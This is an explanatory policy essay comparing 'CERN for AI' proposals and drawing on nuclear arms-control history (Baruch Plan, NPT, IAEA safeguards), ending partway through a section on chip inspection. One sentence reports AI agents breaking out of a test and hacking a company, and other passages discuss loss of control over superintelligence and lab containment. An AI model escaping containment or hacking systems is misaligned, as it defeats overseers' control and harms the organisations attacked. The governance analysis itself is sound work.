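After the Second World War, no European country could easily afford the kind of accelerators that were drawing its physicists to America. Leading scientists, including the Danish physicist Niels Bohr, lobbied governments for a joint laboratory, according to Chatham House, a think tank in London. In 1950 the American physicist Isidor Rabi persuaded UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, to back regional laboratories, and the plan for CERN grew from there.

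Some early plans for CERN included a nuclear reactor, which would have had obvious commercial and military uses. The founders settled on accelerators for basic physics, which had neither. This made it easy to rule out military work and promise to publish the results, because no member was giving up a weapon or a product.

CERN's members stayed together because of the cost of its machines. More than 10,000 scientists and engineers from hundreds of universities and laboratories helped design and build the Large Hadron Collider over about a decade. No company wanted to build a machine like that, so physicists who needed one had to work with a public laboratory. CERN had rivals in the United States, but rushing to find a particle first put nobody in danger.

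Each member state sends two delegates to CERN's council, one for its government and one for its scientists, and they share a single vote. Chatham House thinks this protects CERN from special interests and from the actions of individual states, and cites the council's suspension of Russia's observer status after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The suspension also shows that politics can affect CERN.

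CERN's founders had one more advantage, which was that none of the twelve states was a superpower. CERN is a precedent for medium-sized countries that pool their money to keep up with a larger ally. It is a much weaker precedent for a laboratory shared by rivals that fear each other, as some people propose for the United States and China.

### Shared computers for researchers

The most modest version would give academics the computing power that only large companies can now afford. In March 2023 LAION, a German non-profit that publishes open datasets for training AI, petitioned governments for a public facility with about 100,000 advanced chips, where researchers could build and study open models. This is much like CERN, where outside physicists apply for time on a machine their own universities could not buy.

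The European Union already has a smaller system of this kind. It runs supercomputers with its member states through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking. In late 2024 it chose sites for its first seven "AI factories", which combine a supercomputer with support for researchers and start-ups. TechRadar's *EU reveals sites for major AI factories across Europe* puts the cost at €1.5 billion, half of it from the EU. EuroHPC JU (2025) announced six more in October 2025. The Dutch one will have a new supercomputer and is supposed to help turn research breakthroughs into large-scale applications.

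These machines are useful for studying AI but too small for training frontier models. *CERN for AI*, a 2024 report by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues for the International Center for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, counted about 32,000 AI chips in the eight EuroHPC supercomputers of the time, most of them from an older generation. Microsoft was reportedly aiming for 1.8 million by the end of that year. The AI factories didn't change this much, because chip spending on each was capped at €400 million, enough for around 5,000 of Nvidia's best chips.

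### A laboratory for safety research

A second group wants an international laboratory that studies how to make AI safe but does not build advanced models itself. The AI Safety Project that Ho and colleagues proposed in 2023 is one example. Chatham House lists several other supporters, including the computer scientists Gary Marcus and Holger Hoos, and Ian Hogarth, who chaired Britain's AI Safety Institute. Hoos hopes such a laboratory would be a "beacon" for talented researchers who might otherwise join a company.

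There is a good economic argument for a public AI safety laboratory. If a company develops a better way to test models for dangerous behaviour, its competitors benefit too, so each company has a reason to spend less on such work than would be good for everyone. A public laboratory could supply tests, auditing tools and datasets to all of them. It could also take a broader view of safety than companies do and consult the public about which harms matter most. Chatham House suggests that CERN's council could be a model for governing the laboratory, but doesn't propose a budget.

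The biggest difficulty for a safety laboratory is that it would have to study models that belong to somebody else, whereas CERN owns its accelerators. Chatham House doubted that the companies' voluntary promises of access would mean much without a law behind them. Some tests may also require a copy of the model, which a company would be reluctant to hand over because a leak could help competitors or criminals. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised access to outside evaluators, which would solve part of the problem if they provide it.

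Researchers might also learn less at a separate laboratory than inside a company, where they can watch a new model being trained. Some risks appear only once people use a system for a particular purpose, so researchers at even a well-equipped laboratory would miss them.

### A European laboratory that builds models

In the European Union, the phrase usually means a more competitive project. In July 2024, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen proposed a European AI Research Council to "pool all of our resources, similar to the approach taken with CERN". She wanted Europe to become a leader in AI innovation, and CFG published two reports on how Europe might do so.

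Juijn and colleagues wanted a laboratory that could eventually build its own frontier models, with trustworthiness as its main scientific goal. They asked for €30 billion to €35 billion over three years, most importantly to pay for compute. Researchers would work together at one site, and the chips would be at one to five other sites. The laboratory would publish what it responsibly could and keep the rest secure. Companies could help fund it and build products on its research.

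The second report, CFG's *Building CERN for AI* (January 2025), described how the laboratory would be organised. Programme directors would fund outside teams and could start or stop projects quickly. In-house teams would do the work that needed secrecy or close collaboration. Member countries would keep ultimate control through a board of representatives. Two groups of experts would advise the board, one on whether the laboratory was keeping to its mission and the other on scaling up and releasing its systems. The first members would be from the EU and its close neighbours, along with trusted partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada.

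The system of programme directors comes from ARPA, the American defence research agency that created the forerunner of the internet. CFG chose that model because AI moves quickly and because a report on European competitiveness by Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, had recommended it. The blueprint takes its name and the idea of pooling money from CERN, but its research methods draw more on ARPA.

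Von der Leyen announced an investment programme called InvestAI at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. She again used the phrase "CERN for AI", this time for a public-private partnership for "gigafactories", very large data centres where European companies and scientists could train advanced models. This plan was closer to shared computing than to the research council she had proposed seven months earlier. According to Commersant, the European Investment Bank later agreed to help groups of companies turn their ideas into projects that could attract loans.

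The Commission opened the bidding on 30 July 2026. *EU Launches €10B Public Funding Push for Seven AI Gigafactories* (eWeek, 2026) reports that the plan had grown from five sites to seven, with up to €10 billion of public money and at least €20 billion from private investors. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026) notes that only about €1 billion had been committed and that the chips would be American. The planned total is close to what CFG had asked for, but it would pay for seven privately led data centres with no common research programme.

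The EU came closer to the laboratory CFG proposed on 2 December 2026, when Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland and the Commission launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI). Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026) describes an open, non-profit laboratory for research that is too long-term for private investors and needs too much computing power for universities. It will start with more than €1 billion. Private partners, including the chipmaker AMD, have committed €800 million over five years, and the countries plan to provide 100 million hours of chip time a year. EFAI is expected to begin work in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*.

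A hundred million chip-hours a year would keep about 11,400 chips running continuously. Elon Musk's xAI already had a cluster of 100,000 in 2024. EFAI therefore can't win by training larger versions of the companies' existing models, and its founders say they want to look beyond large language models. MLex's *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning* describes plans for a similarly named laboratory whose early priorities included robots and other physical AI, and "world models", which learn to predict how an environment will change. Looking beyond language models is a sensible choice for a small laboratory, and the insistence on open science follows CERN's example. But the result would be very different from the institution that CFG thought necessary to compete at the frontier.

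### One laboratory for the world

The fourth version would end the competition by allowing only a single international laboratory to develop advanced AI. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose this in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a loosely defined term for AI that can do most of what people can. Member states would forbid all other training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a tenth of the compute that Juijn and colleagues give for GPT-4. Companies could still build smaller, specialised models.

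Cloud computing companies already track how much computing their customers use, so governments would begin by ordering them to block large training runs. Members would check one another's compliance. Later they would keep a directory of advanced chips and refuse to export chips or chipmaking equipment to countries outside the agreement. MAGIC would thus depend on something like an IAEA for AI, which many people treat as an alternative to a CERN for AI.

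The laboratory's researchers would first try to match the abilities of models at about the level of GPT-4, using designs that people could understand and keep within known limits. They would build more capable systems only after proving these safe. If they couldn't, they would stop and wait for a breakthrough. The first benefits for members would probably be scientific, from specialised systems like AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. More general systems would come later.

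The laboratory would not be connected to the internet. Staff would work in separate compartments, accept monitoring of their private lives and face prison for revealing secrets. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest locating the laboratory in a neutral country such as Singapore. They acknowledge that secrecy and central control could slow safety research, and that opening the laboratory to every member's scientists would make it less secure. Their solution is to let many countries join the agreement but limit the most sensitive work to a few people.

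*Taking control* (2023) combines the same laboratory with a worldwide cap on compute, so that its researchers could study dangerous systems without worrying about who was catching up. Hausenloy and colleagues set aside whether governments would agree to the plan. That is a large omission, because the laboratory's main advantage over the other three versions is the ban on everyone else.

| Version | Problem it is meant to solve | Supporters | Money | Control |
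|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared computing | Universities can't afford enough compute | LAION; the EU has built a smaller system | €1.5 billion for the first seven EU AI factories | The EU and host countries |
| Safety research | Companies do too little research that also helps their competitors | Marcus, Hogarth, Hoos | No agreed figure | Possibly a council of states |
| European laboratory | Europe depends on foreign AI | Von der Leyen, CFG | CFG asked for €30–35 billion over three years; EFAI starts with over €1 billion | In CFG's design, a board of member countries |
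| Monopoly (MAGIC) | Competition pushes developers to take risks | Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis | Support from member states | Member states, under a treaty |

### How much of CERN's success would carry over?

CERN's members studied basic science, and parts of AI safety research are similar. Interpretability, for example, is the attempt to understand what happens inside a model, and a discovery about it could be valuable to everyone without being a product. But a frontier model is a product as soon as it works, so the members of a joint laboratory that trained one would have to decide who could sell it and who would get the money, which CERN's members have rarely had to argue about.

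Open publication would be harder still, because even a laboratory that kept its model weights secret could publish dangerous methods. Hausenloy and colleagues point out that a technique for getting the same ability out of a smaller model could, if it leaked, make the largest models much more powerful. They would vet research before sharing it, even with scientists from member countries.

CERN's rule against military work would also exclude some of the work that supporters of a CERN for AI want. Juijn and colleagues hope a European laboratory would help defend against cyberattacks. But a model that is good at finding weaknesses in software would help attackers too, so a ban on military projects would be hard to apply.

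Juijn and colleagues judge frontier AI too expensive for any one European government or company, which is a good reason for European countries to work together. The expense gives American companies little reason to join them, since Microsoft said it would spend $80 billion on infrastructure in 2025 alone, more than twice what CFG wanted for three years. The members of an AI laboratory would also have to keep finding money for new chips, whereas an accelerator can serve physicists for decades. They could start quickly, though, because chips and servers can be added in batches, as Chatham House notes.

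Private competition may be the biggest difference. An AI researcher can usually get a better machine and far higher pay by joining a company, but no company has a better machine for studying the Higgs boson, a particle that CERN discovered in 2012. Juijn and colleagues report that Google DeepMind has offered top researchers millions of dollars in shares, and that more than 13% of AI researchers who went to graduate school in Europe leave for the United States. CERN itself turned to a company for help with AI in October 2026, when it signed a statement of intent with the French developer Mistral to build a model trained on billions of simulated particle collisions (Constantin, 2026, *CERN and Mistral plan an AI foundation model for particle physics*).

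Like the original CERN, the European version is an attempt by friendly countries to keep their scientists and catch up with America. The shared computing and safety research versions have more of CERN's scientific character. None of the four has both CERN's politics and its scientific character, and MAGIC has very little of either.

### Is a detailed plan what's missing?

Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, wants companies and governments to merge their frontier projects gradually. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, he says that students asked him why a CERN for AI was controversial, and that he gave a poor answer about vested interests. He later decided that the main obstacle was the lack of a detailed plan showing companies and countries why they should take part.

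His own plan has four steps. A small coalition would first develop chips and data centres secure enough to keep model weights from even the most capable thieves. It would then pool safety research, have experts from each company test the others' models, and agree on how much risk to accept. Only then would it combine chips, engineers and secret methods to build AI well beyond human ability. Finally, it would spread the benefits around the world by giving people remote access to its best systems or releasing weaker ones.

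The members could start small. One company might commit 1% of its compute, a second might match it, and the first might then go to 3%. They could also sign contracts that take effect only once enough others have signed. Brundage wants the United States to lead, with early help from its closest intelligence partners and the countries that make chips and chipmaking equipment. He thinks China's role can't be put off for long.

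He is unsure what to do about military uses and doesn't settle who would profit from the technology. He also suspects that companies would need special permission under antitrust law, a problem that became more concrete when subscribers sued four of them in September 2026. Like Bostrom, he considers the risk that a member might run a secret project. His suggestions include dividing up knowledge of the most valuable methods, so that nobody could leave with all of them, and voting rules that would stop a country from delaying the joint project while it caught up.

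The European experience gives some reason to doubt that a plan was the main thing missing, since political will and money were scarcer there. CFG's blueprint had a mission, a budget, a governance structure and even a suitable article of an EU treaty, but almost two years later European governments launched a laboratory with a small fraction of that budget. Brundage is discussing a harder problem, though. CFG had to persuade governments that already wanted to work together, whereas nobody has yet written a comparable plan that gives the leading American companies and the US and Chinese governments each a good reason to join.

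### Would another laboratory feed the race?

A new laboratory that trains frontier models adds a competitor, even if its founders care about safety. The leaders can ignore it if it falls far behind, but they have another reason to hurry if it starts to catch up. The governments funding it may also become impatient with precautions after spending billions to avoid being left behind.

Brundage thinks a joint project could have the opposite effect. Several companies are now close competitors, so one that stops to fix a safety problem may fall behind. If most of the chips and the best engineers were in one project, it could pause without being overtaken, even by a smaller competitor that ignored safety altogether. Safety experts could also work on the most capable model instead of whichever one their employer owned.

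This reply works only if the project takes people and chips away from the existing competitors. A European laboratory with its own money and chips mostly doesn't, although it may hire a few researchers who would otherwise have gone to California. EFAI is probably too small to speed up the race much, but if it found a much better way to build AI and published it, every company could use the result. Brundage's project would have little effect on the race at first, since a company that contributes 1% of its compute can still use the other 99% to compete. His project also starts with security and safety work, so its early steps don't create a new frontier developer.

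The objection applies less to safety research and shared computing, because neither requires a new frontier model. They could still help companies indirectly, by training researchers whom the companies then hire or by making it easier to use more powerful systems with confidence.

MAGIC would avoid the problem by making competition illegal. CERN has no power to stop anyone else from building an accelerator, although Hausenloy and colleagues cite it as a project that keeps control of a technology by concentrating it in one place. The United States began a larger collider in Texas and abandoned it in 1993, mainly because of the cost. CERN's members can share their results with outsiders because they don't need to keep anyone else from using them.

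The closer precedent is the American plan of 1946, under which nations would have given up the dangerous parts of atomic energy to an international authority that owned or controlled them. As in the AI proposal, a joint institution would have done the dangerous work so that nobody else had to be trusted with it. The consultants behind the 1946 plan thought inspectors couldn't keep national atomic programmes safe, and Hausenloy and colleagues similarly think it is too late to inspect an advanced AI after somebody has built it.

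Brundage accepts that his proposal is a lot like the 1946 plan and might fail in the same way, but he sees two differences that could help. Companies developed AI, whereas the atomic bomb began as a secret military project, so governments may be less attached to having their own. The supply of advanced chips also depends on a few firms, above all the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of a machine that the most advanced chip factories need. The first difference is already shrinking as governments come to see AI as a source of military power, and the second will last only until China can make its own such machines.

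## Why did states accept some nuclear controls and reject others?

In 1946 the Soviet Union rejected an American plan for an international authority that would own the dangerous parts of atomic energy. By the late 1970s most industrial countries were letting foreign inspectors check their uranium. They accepted inspection as part of a deal that gave them something in return and let the superpowers keep their bombs.

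### The plan of 1946

In 1944, before anyone had built an atomic bomb, Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the project and start negotiating international control. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) report in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that Bohr thought he had impressed Roosevelt, but Roosevelt had mostly concluded that Bohr might be a security risk. International control became official policy within months of Hiroshima. Stalin agreed in December 1945 to a UN commission on atomic energy, and the State Department set up a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal to decide what the United States should propose there.

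The committee's consultants, led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, finished their report in March 1946. They proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own all the uranium mines and every plant that could make material for a bomb. Countries could still run power stations on fuel from the authority, which would license and inspect the stations. The Acheson–Lilienthal plan would have made violations easier to recognise, because any national enrichment plant would have been a violation and inspectors would not have had to work out what it was for. The authority would also have spread its plants among several countries, so that no state would hold all of them if the arrangement collapsed.

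The consultants relied heavily on a technical fix called denaturing. They hoped the authority could make reactor fuel useless for weapons by adding another isotope that would be hard to remove. Other scientists called this impractical as soon as the report became public, and it has never worked well enough. The report also left open whether the United States would destroy its existing bombs or hand them to the UN.

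President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the plan. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for other people's ideas and rewrote parts of it. His version returned mining and refining to private companies and added swift punishment for violators, possibly including atomic attack. No permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment. Baruch told the UN commission on 14 June, "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead" (Williams 2005, Carnegie Endowment).

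Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months, each country would punish its own violators, and the veto would stay. In December ten members of the commission voted for the American plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which was widely understood as a veto.

### Why did the Soviet Union refuse?

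The order of steps in Baruch's plan alone gave Stalin a good reason to refuse. The plan began with a survey of Soviet uranium and other resources, while the United States would keep its bombs until much later. Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, complained that the Soviets held only two cards, the secrecy of their research and of their uranium supplies, and that Washington wanted to see both before deciding whether to keep playing.

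Stalin probably wouldn't have accepted a fairer sequence either. He had committed himself after August 1945 to building a bomb, and he didn't want any foreign inspectors in the country. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own bomb.

Many American officials wanted to keep their bombs too. They believed the Soviet Union was many years from building one, though it tested its first in August 1949. They also saw American bombs as a cheap way to defend Europe after most of the troops had gone home. Their confidence rested partly on ignorance. In January 1946 one group of military planners assumed that 196 bombs were available, when the country had about seven.

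According to Hatz's review, the RAND Corporation's *Insights from nuclear history for AI governance* (Boudreaux et al., 2025) argues that the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent, and that a rival won't think an AI agreement fair if it does the same. Zaidi and Dafoe are more pessimistic, because they think several causes would each have been enough to defeat the plan. The public argument was mostly about the veto, which hardly mattered. As the columnist Walter Lippmann and others pointed out at the time, only the threat of war could stop a great power caught cheating, whether or not it had a veto.

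If Zaidi and Dafoe are right, a fair plan is necessary but not sufficient. Their list of what might have changed the outcome is discouraging. It includes Stalin's death in 1945, equal military power on both sides, and an American attack that destroyed the Soviet programme.

### From Atoms for Peace to compulsory inspections

When Eisenhower gave his "Atoms for Peace" speech in December 1953, the Soviet Union and Britain also had the bomb. He suggested that governments contribute some nuclear material to an international agency for use in power, medicine and farming, rather than hand over their nuclear industries, as the United States had earlier proposed. The IAEA, founded in 1957, never became a large store of material, but it helped countries with peaceful projects and inspected some of what they built. At first it inspected only the plants and materials that a government had agreed to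 place under safeguards.

By the early 1960s the Americans were worried about how many countries might build a bomb. Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, named eight that might do so within about ten years: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* describes how the United States and the Soviet Union then formed a tacit partnership to stop the spread and began serious negotiations in 1965. Although they were rivals able to destroy each other, they shared this goal because neither gained from a West German or Japanese bomb.

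The NPT of 1968 required much less of the nuclear powers than the Baruch Plan had, because it let them keep their weapons. The other members gave up a weapon that most of them didn't have and would have found expensive. Many were also American allies, who could rely on American nuclear weapons for protection. The treaty offered the members without nuclear weapons help with nuclear technology and some assurance that their neighbours were making the same promise. Any member could leave at three months' notice if its supreme interests were at stake.

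Inspection was still unpopular in West Germany and Japan, where companies feared that inspectors would slow them down or pass secrets to competitors. President Johnson tried to reassure them in December 1967 by offering to open American civilian plants to the IAEA too. After the treaty took effect in 1970, a committee open to all the agency's members negotiated a standard agreement for these wider inspections, as Mayhew and colleagues recount. The agreement limited inspectors' routine access to agreed points in declared plants, which made it easier to accept but later helped Iraq to cheat.

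The superpowers were slower to let inspectors into their own military sites. They verified their first missile treaties in the 1970s with satellites and other intelligence, and accepted inspectors at each other's missile bases only in 1987. In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) conclude that the IAEA is mainly a model for monitoring regional powers, because the great powers have never accepted anything as intrusive. They also find no clear case in which major powers restricted a powerful military technology without having a substitute for it; Nixon could give up biological weapons because the United States had nuclear ones.

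### Do the same conditions hold for AI?

After Hiroshima, people could see what an atomic bomb did without relying on theory. Zaidi and Dafoe think this shock, at the end of a terrible war, led governments to take such radical plans seriously. In 2021 they described the risk of AI accidents as "more subtle, theory dependent, or fantastic seeming". That is less true now that AI agents have broken out of a test and hacked a company, and the heads of the leading laboratories have asked for a slower pace. But President Trump still dismisses such warnings. Many scientists and developers in both countries share the fear, but it is much less clear that the two governments do.

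In the 1940s governments also owned the plants and employed the scientists, so a government that signed a treaty could carry it out. Private companies lead the work on AI, and they would have to open their data centres and models to inspection. West German and Japanese companies in the 1960s also worried that inspections would expose their secrets, but many others could build power stations like theirs, while an AI company's secrets may be most of its value.

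*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) points out that private ownership of AI may help, because governments may find it easier to regulate companies than to restrain their own projects. But O'Keefe also expects governments to go easy on companies they rely on for national security. This leniency seems likely to grow, since few governments would want to lose access to a model like the one cited in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026), an Anthropic model that found thousands of unknown security flaws in every major operating system and browser.

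AI most resembles nuclear technology in the supply of equipment. In the 1950s and 1960s only a few countries could sell a reactor or enriched fuel, so they could make inspection a condition of sale. O'Keefe says that TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes 90% of advanced AI chips. The United States and its allies contribute more than 90% of the value of the whole supply chain. This advantage may not last. Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that it will halve within five to ten years, and cases in which Chinese buyers got restricted chips through intermediaries or rented them from cloud companies. (They disclose that the AI model Claude wrote most of this part of their article.) If powerful AI became cheap enough for almost anyone to build, nuclear history would be a poor guide. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, suggests that governments might then learn more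 from genetic engineering.

The United States has also been unsure what purpose its control of chips should serve. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that divided the world into three groups and placed almost no restrictions on close allies' access to advanced chips, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). The Trump administration withdrew the rule two days before it was due to take effect, saying that it would have stifled American innovation. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell one of its better chips to approved customers in China if the government got a quarter of the revenue. Selling chips for money leaves the United States with less to offer other countries in exchange for safety.

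Mutual vulnerability is the condition that AI most clearly lacks. Once the United States and the Soviet Union could each survive an attack and destroy the other in return, more bombs added little. Zaidi and Dafoe see no such plateau for AI. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* similarly argues that a country either has the bomb or doesn't, and even an old, crude one changes how others treat it, whereas AI's value rises continuously with its quality. It is therefore hard to say when two AI powers would both have enough to stop. If superintelligence is as hard to control as MIRI's researchers think, both countries are already vulnerable to whichever builds it first, but that would produce an agreement only if both governments believed it.

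It is also less obvious what anyone would offer in return for restraint on AI. In 1968 a country without nuclear technology had few ways to get it except from the countries behind the treaty. Anyone can now use a capable AI model for a small fee, or download a slightly older one. The best remaining offer is probably large amounts of computing power, which is scarce, but offering it could backfire. India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, with heavy water from the United States. Dodge and Hochberg think Atoms for Peace spread the means to make weapons and expect AI agreements to do the same.

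### What have the United States and China agreed?

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The promise was useful but easy to make, because neither government had wanted to hand that decision to AI.

The public positions of the United States and China moved further apart in 2025. In February, Vice President J.D. Vance told the Paris AI summit that he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety. In July, the two governments published AI plans within days of each other. The American plan was about winning a race, while the Chinese plan called for international cooperation. China's premier presented the Chinese plan together with the proposal for a World AI Cooperation Organization. Neither plan limited how capable a model could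 be.

Dodge and Hochberg believe China wants arms control because it is behind. In their view, the United States would obey an agreement while China cheated and caught up. As evidence, they cite China's past conduct under trade agreements, German violations of the Treaty of Versailles, and Soviet violations of arms control treaties. These cases are good evidence that an agreement without inspections would be worth little to the United States, but weaker evidence that China would refuse or evade any agreement, because a country that is behind also has an interest in slowing a race it might lose.

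In 1946 the United States led in nuclear weapons and proposed international control, which the Soviet Union suspected was a trap. With AI, the positions have partly reversed. China is behind and is asking for international rules, and American critics suspect a trap. The suspicion is reasonable in both cases, because any limit on a race helps one side more than the other. Boudreaux and colleagues think a broad agreement is unlikely until the major powers share an idea of "AI stability", meaning a balance in which each would be better off if both held back.

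### Copying the bargain

O'Keefe, who used to work at OpenAI, took the name of Chips for Peace from Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech. Members would promise to regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits with countries that would otherwise miss out, and keep chips and dangerous models from countries that refused to join. An international body would set standards and governments would apply them. Experts from that body, or other members, would check the results, and a country that broke the rules could lose its supply of chips.

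The plan makes most sense for countries that will never build a frontier model. They could get subsidised access to the best models, help adapting them to local needs, computing power or cash. O'Keefe wants these countries to say what would attract them before the terms are settled. He knows that many poorer countries were disappointed by what the IAEA gave them. He also sees a danger in giving too much, since a country could leave the agreement and keep any chips and model weights it had received. Sharing access to a model hosted elsewhere would avoid this, but the country would depend on a supplier that could cut it off.

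O'Keefe expected the United States and its democratic allies to lead, and left open whether China should join. Belfield proposes something similar in his Secure Chips Agreement, which would ban sales of advanced chips to countries that fail inspection. He notes that the IAEA worked for a decade before the NPT reinforced it, so the inspectorate and the export rule needn't start together. Both plans depend on American willingness to trade chips for safety, and there is little of it at the moment.

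Emery-Xu and colleagues call their version NPT+. A few states would have the most advanced AI, keep it from spreading, and follow norms about how to use it. Hatz adds that these states would share some of the benefits. Emery-Xu and colleagues think this is the only multilateral option for a powerful military technology that has a strong historical precedent. The great powers might accept it because it would require less intrusive inspection of them than a ban on development would.

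But NPT+ would leave the leading countries free to keep building. That was tolerable with nuclear weapons because a stored bomb is fairly safe, and most of the danger lies in somebody deciding to use it. Emery-Xu and colleagues recognise that developing AI may itself be dangerous. A treaty that kept superintelligence from terrorists while the United States and China raced to build it would do little about the risk of losing control. They also consider tighter restrictions with verification, and an international monopoly like the one proposed in 1946, and conclude that it is too soon to say which option is most feasible.

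### Could the threat of sabotage replace a treaty?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. The name comes from mutual assured destruction, the idea that neither nuclear superpower would attack because the other would destroy it in return. As Hatz explains, the fear that rivals could attack its AI infrastructure would keep each country from trying to gain dominance through superintelligence. The attack might be a hack that ruins a training run or, at worst, a missile strike on a data centre.

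Threats to damage large data centres are attractive because they require no agreement or trust. These data centres are hard to hide and easy to damage. If Boudreaux and colleagues are right that mutual vulnerability made the NPT possible, such threats might create the mutual vulnerability that AI lacks and give the United States and China a reason to negotiate.

A threat to stop a rival from building superintelligence works differently from nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power retaliates after an attack, and an attack is hard to miss. A country that wants to stop a superintelligence has to act beforehand, based on a guess about how close its rival is. If it overestimates the rival's progress, it could launch an unprovoked attack on a nuclear-armed country, and if it underestimates that progress, it could act too late. Each side would also have a reason to hide its best work and move it underground,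 which would make these guesses less accurate.

Attacks on nuclear programmes suggest that bombing can make them harder to monitor. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Iraq responded with a larger secret effort to enrich uranium. In June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites and destroyed a lot of equipment, but Iran then restricted inspectors' access, and the IAEA could no longer verify what had happened to more than 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium.

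### Has the nuclear model failed?

Iraq had joined the NPT, and IAEA inspectors regularly visited its declared plants. They mostly checked what Iraq chose to declare, and they reported nothing seriously wrong. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered a large secret weapons programme, some of it at a site they had been visiting for years.

The inspectors did better in North Korea, where they found in 1992 that the country's account of its plutonium didn't match their samples. North Korea refused them access to two more sites and announced that it would leave the NPT. The IAEA's board can do little more in such a case than report it to the Security Council, where China opposed sanctions. A deal with the United States froze the programme in 1994 but collapsed in 2002. North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The veto that Baruch had wanted to abolish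 protected a small country with a powerful neighbour, a case his critics had largely overlooked.

An exile group exposed Iran's secret enrichment plant in 2002. After years of sanctions, Iran accepted strict limits and more inspections in a 2015 agreement, which the United States abandoned in 2018. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its obligations, and Israel attacked the next day. The United States and Israel attacked again in February 2026. In September the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, was still trying to restore normal inspections. According to Global Issues, he called himself "stubbornly optimistic" about Iran and pointed to progress in Syria as proof that old cases can be resolved.

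Treaties between the nuclear powers have fared worse. New START, which limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each, expired in February 2026 without a successor. Russia had suspended its participation three years earlier. China was never a party. Arms Control Today reports that American officials put China's arsenal in the low 600s and that China has 350 launchers in new missile silos. The next treaty may need to include China as well as the United States and Russia, and China won't want to freeze its arsenal while it is the smallest of the three.

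In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues examined 128 arms control agreements made between 1817 and 2021. Nearly 40% had no oversight. States made 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the following decade. Wan and colleagues conclude that such agreements need some trust at a moment when both sides feel very vulnerable, and that this moment has passed.

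They suggest that willing states could start without the others, as 111 states did when they signed a ban on cluster munitions that the United States, Russia and China rejected. The NPT also began without two nuclear powers, France and China, which joined only in 1992, but it included the two most important ones, the United States and the Soviet Union. A treaty on frontier AI that included neither the United States nor China would cover almost none of the leading developers.

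The NPT is still in force, but its review conferences failed in 2015 over a proposed conference on weapons in the Middle East, in 2022 over the Russian occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear plant, and in 2026 over Iran.

Critics conclude that nobody should copy this system. In 2023, a month after OpenAI called for something like an IAEA for AI, an article from the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, said that if the fears about AI were justified and such an agency was the remedy, "we're already doomed". Dodge and Hochberg want the United States to deny chips to its adversaries and move as fast as it can on AI.

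Defenders of the system point to the countries that never built a bomb. Of McNamara's eight countries, China, Israel, India and South Africa built nuclear weapons, though South Africa later dismantled its own. The other four, Sweden, Australia, Japan and Germany, never built any. Nine countries have the bomb today, and none tested its first one while a member of the NPT. The treaty wasn't the only reason for this restraint, because American protection, the cost of a bomb and pressure from Washington also held countries back. But inspections helped reassure governments that their neighbours weren't building bombs either, and without that reassurance some would probably have reconsidered.

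Both sides have a point, because they judge the system by different standards. The system has limited the number of countries with nuclear weapons quite well, but it has never had the power to stop a determined government. It also did little to restrain the two countries that designed it. The world had roughly 40,000 nuclear warheads when states signed the NPT in 1968 and about 70,000 in 1986. An AI agreement with the same strengths and weaknesses might keep a tenth country from building a superintelligence, but not the first or the second.

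## Can AI chips be inspected the way the IAEA inspects uranium?

Governments won't restrain their own AI developers for long unless they can check that other governments are doing the same. The IAEA has checked nuclear material for more than sixty years, and inspectors could count AI chips by much the same methods. Finding out what the chips have computed is harder, and nobody has finished the equipment that two countries that distrust each other would need for that. Chip counts will also become less useful, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer chips.

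### How safeguards work

A state starts the process by declaring its nuclear material. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023), each non-nuclear member of the NPT reports which sites hold uranium or plutonium and how much, except for mines, mills and some waste stores. Site operators keep the underlying records, which list the type, amount, form and location of the material in each area, according to *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026). The state also submits floor plans, which inspectors compare with the building during and after construction, partly to rule out hidden rooms.

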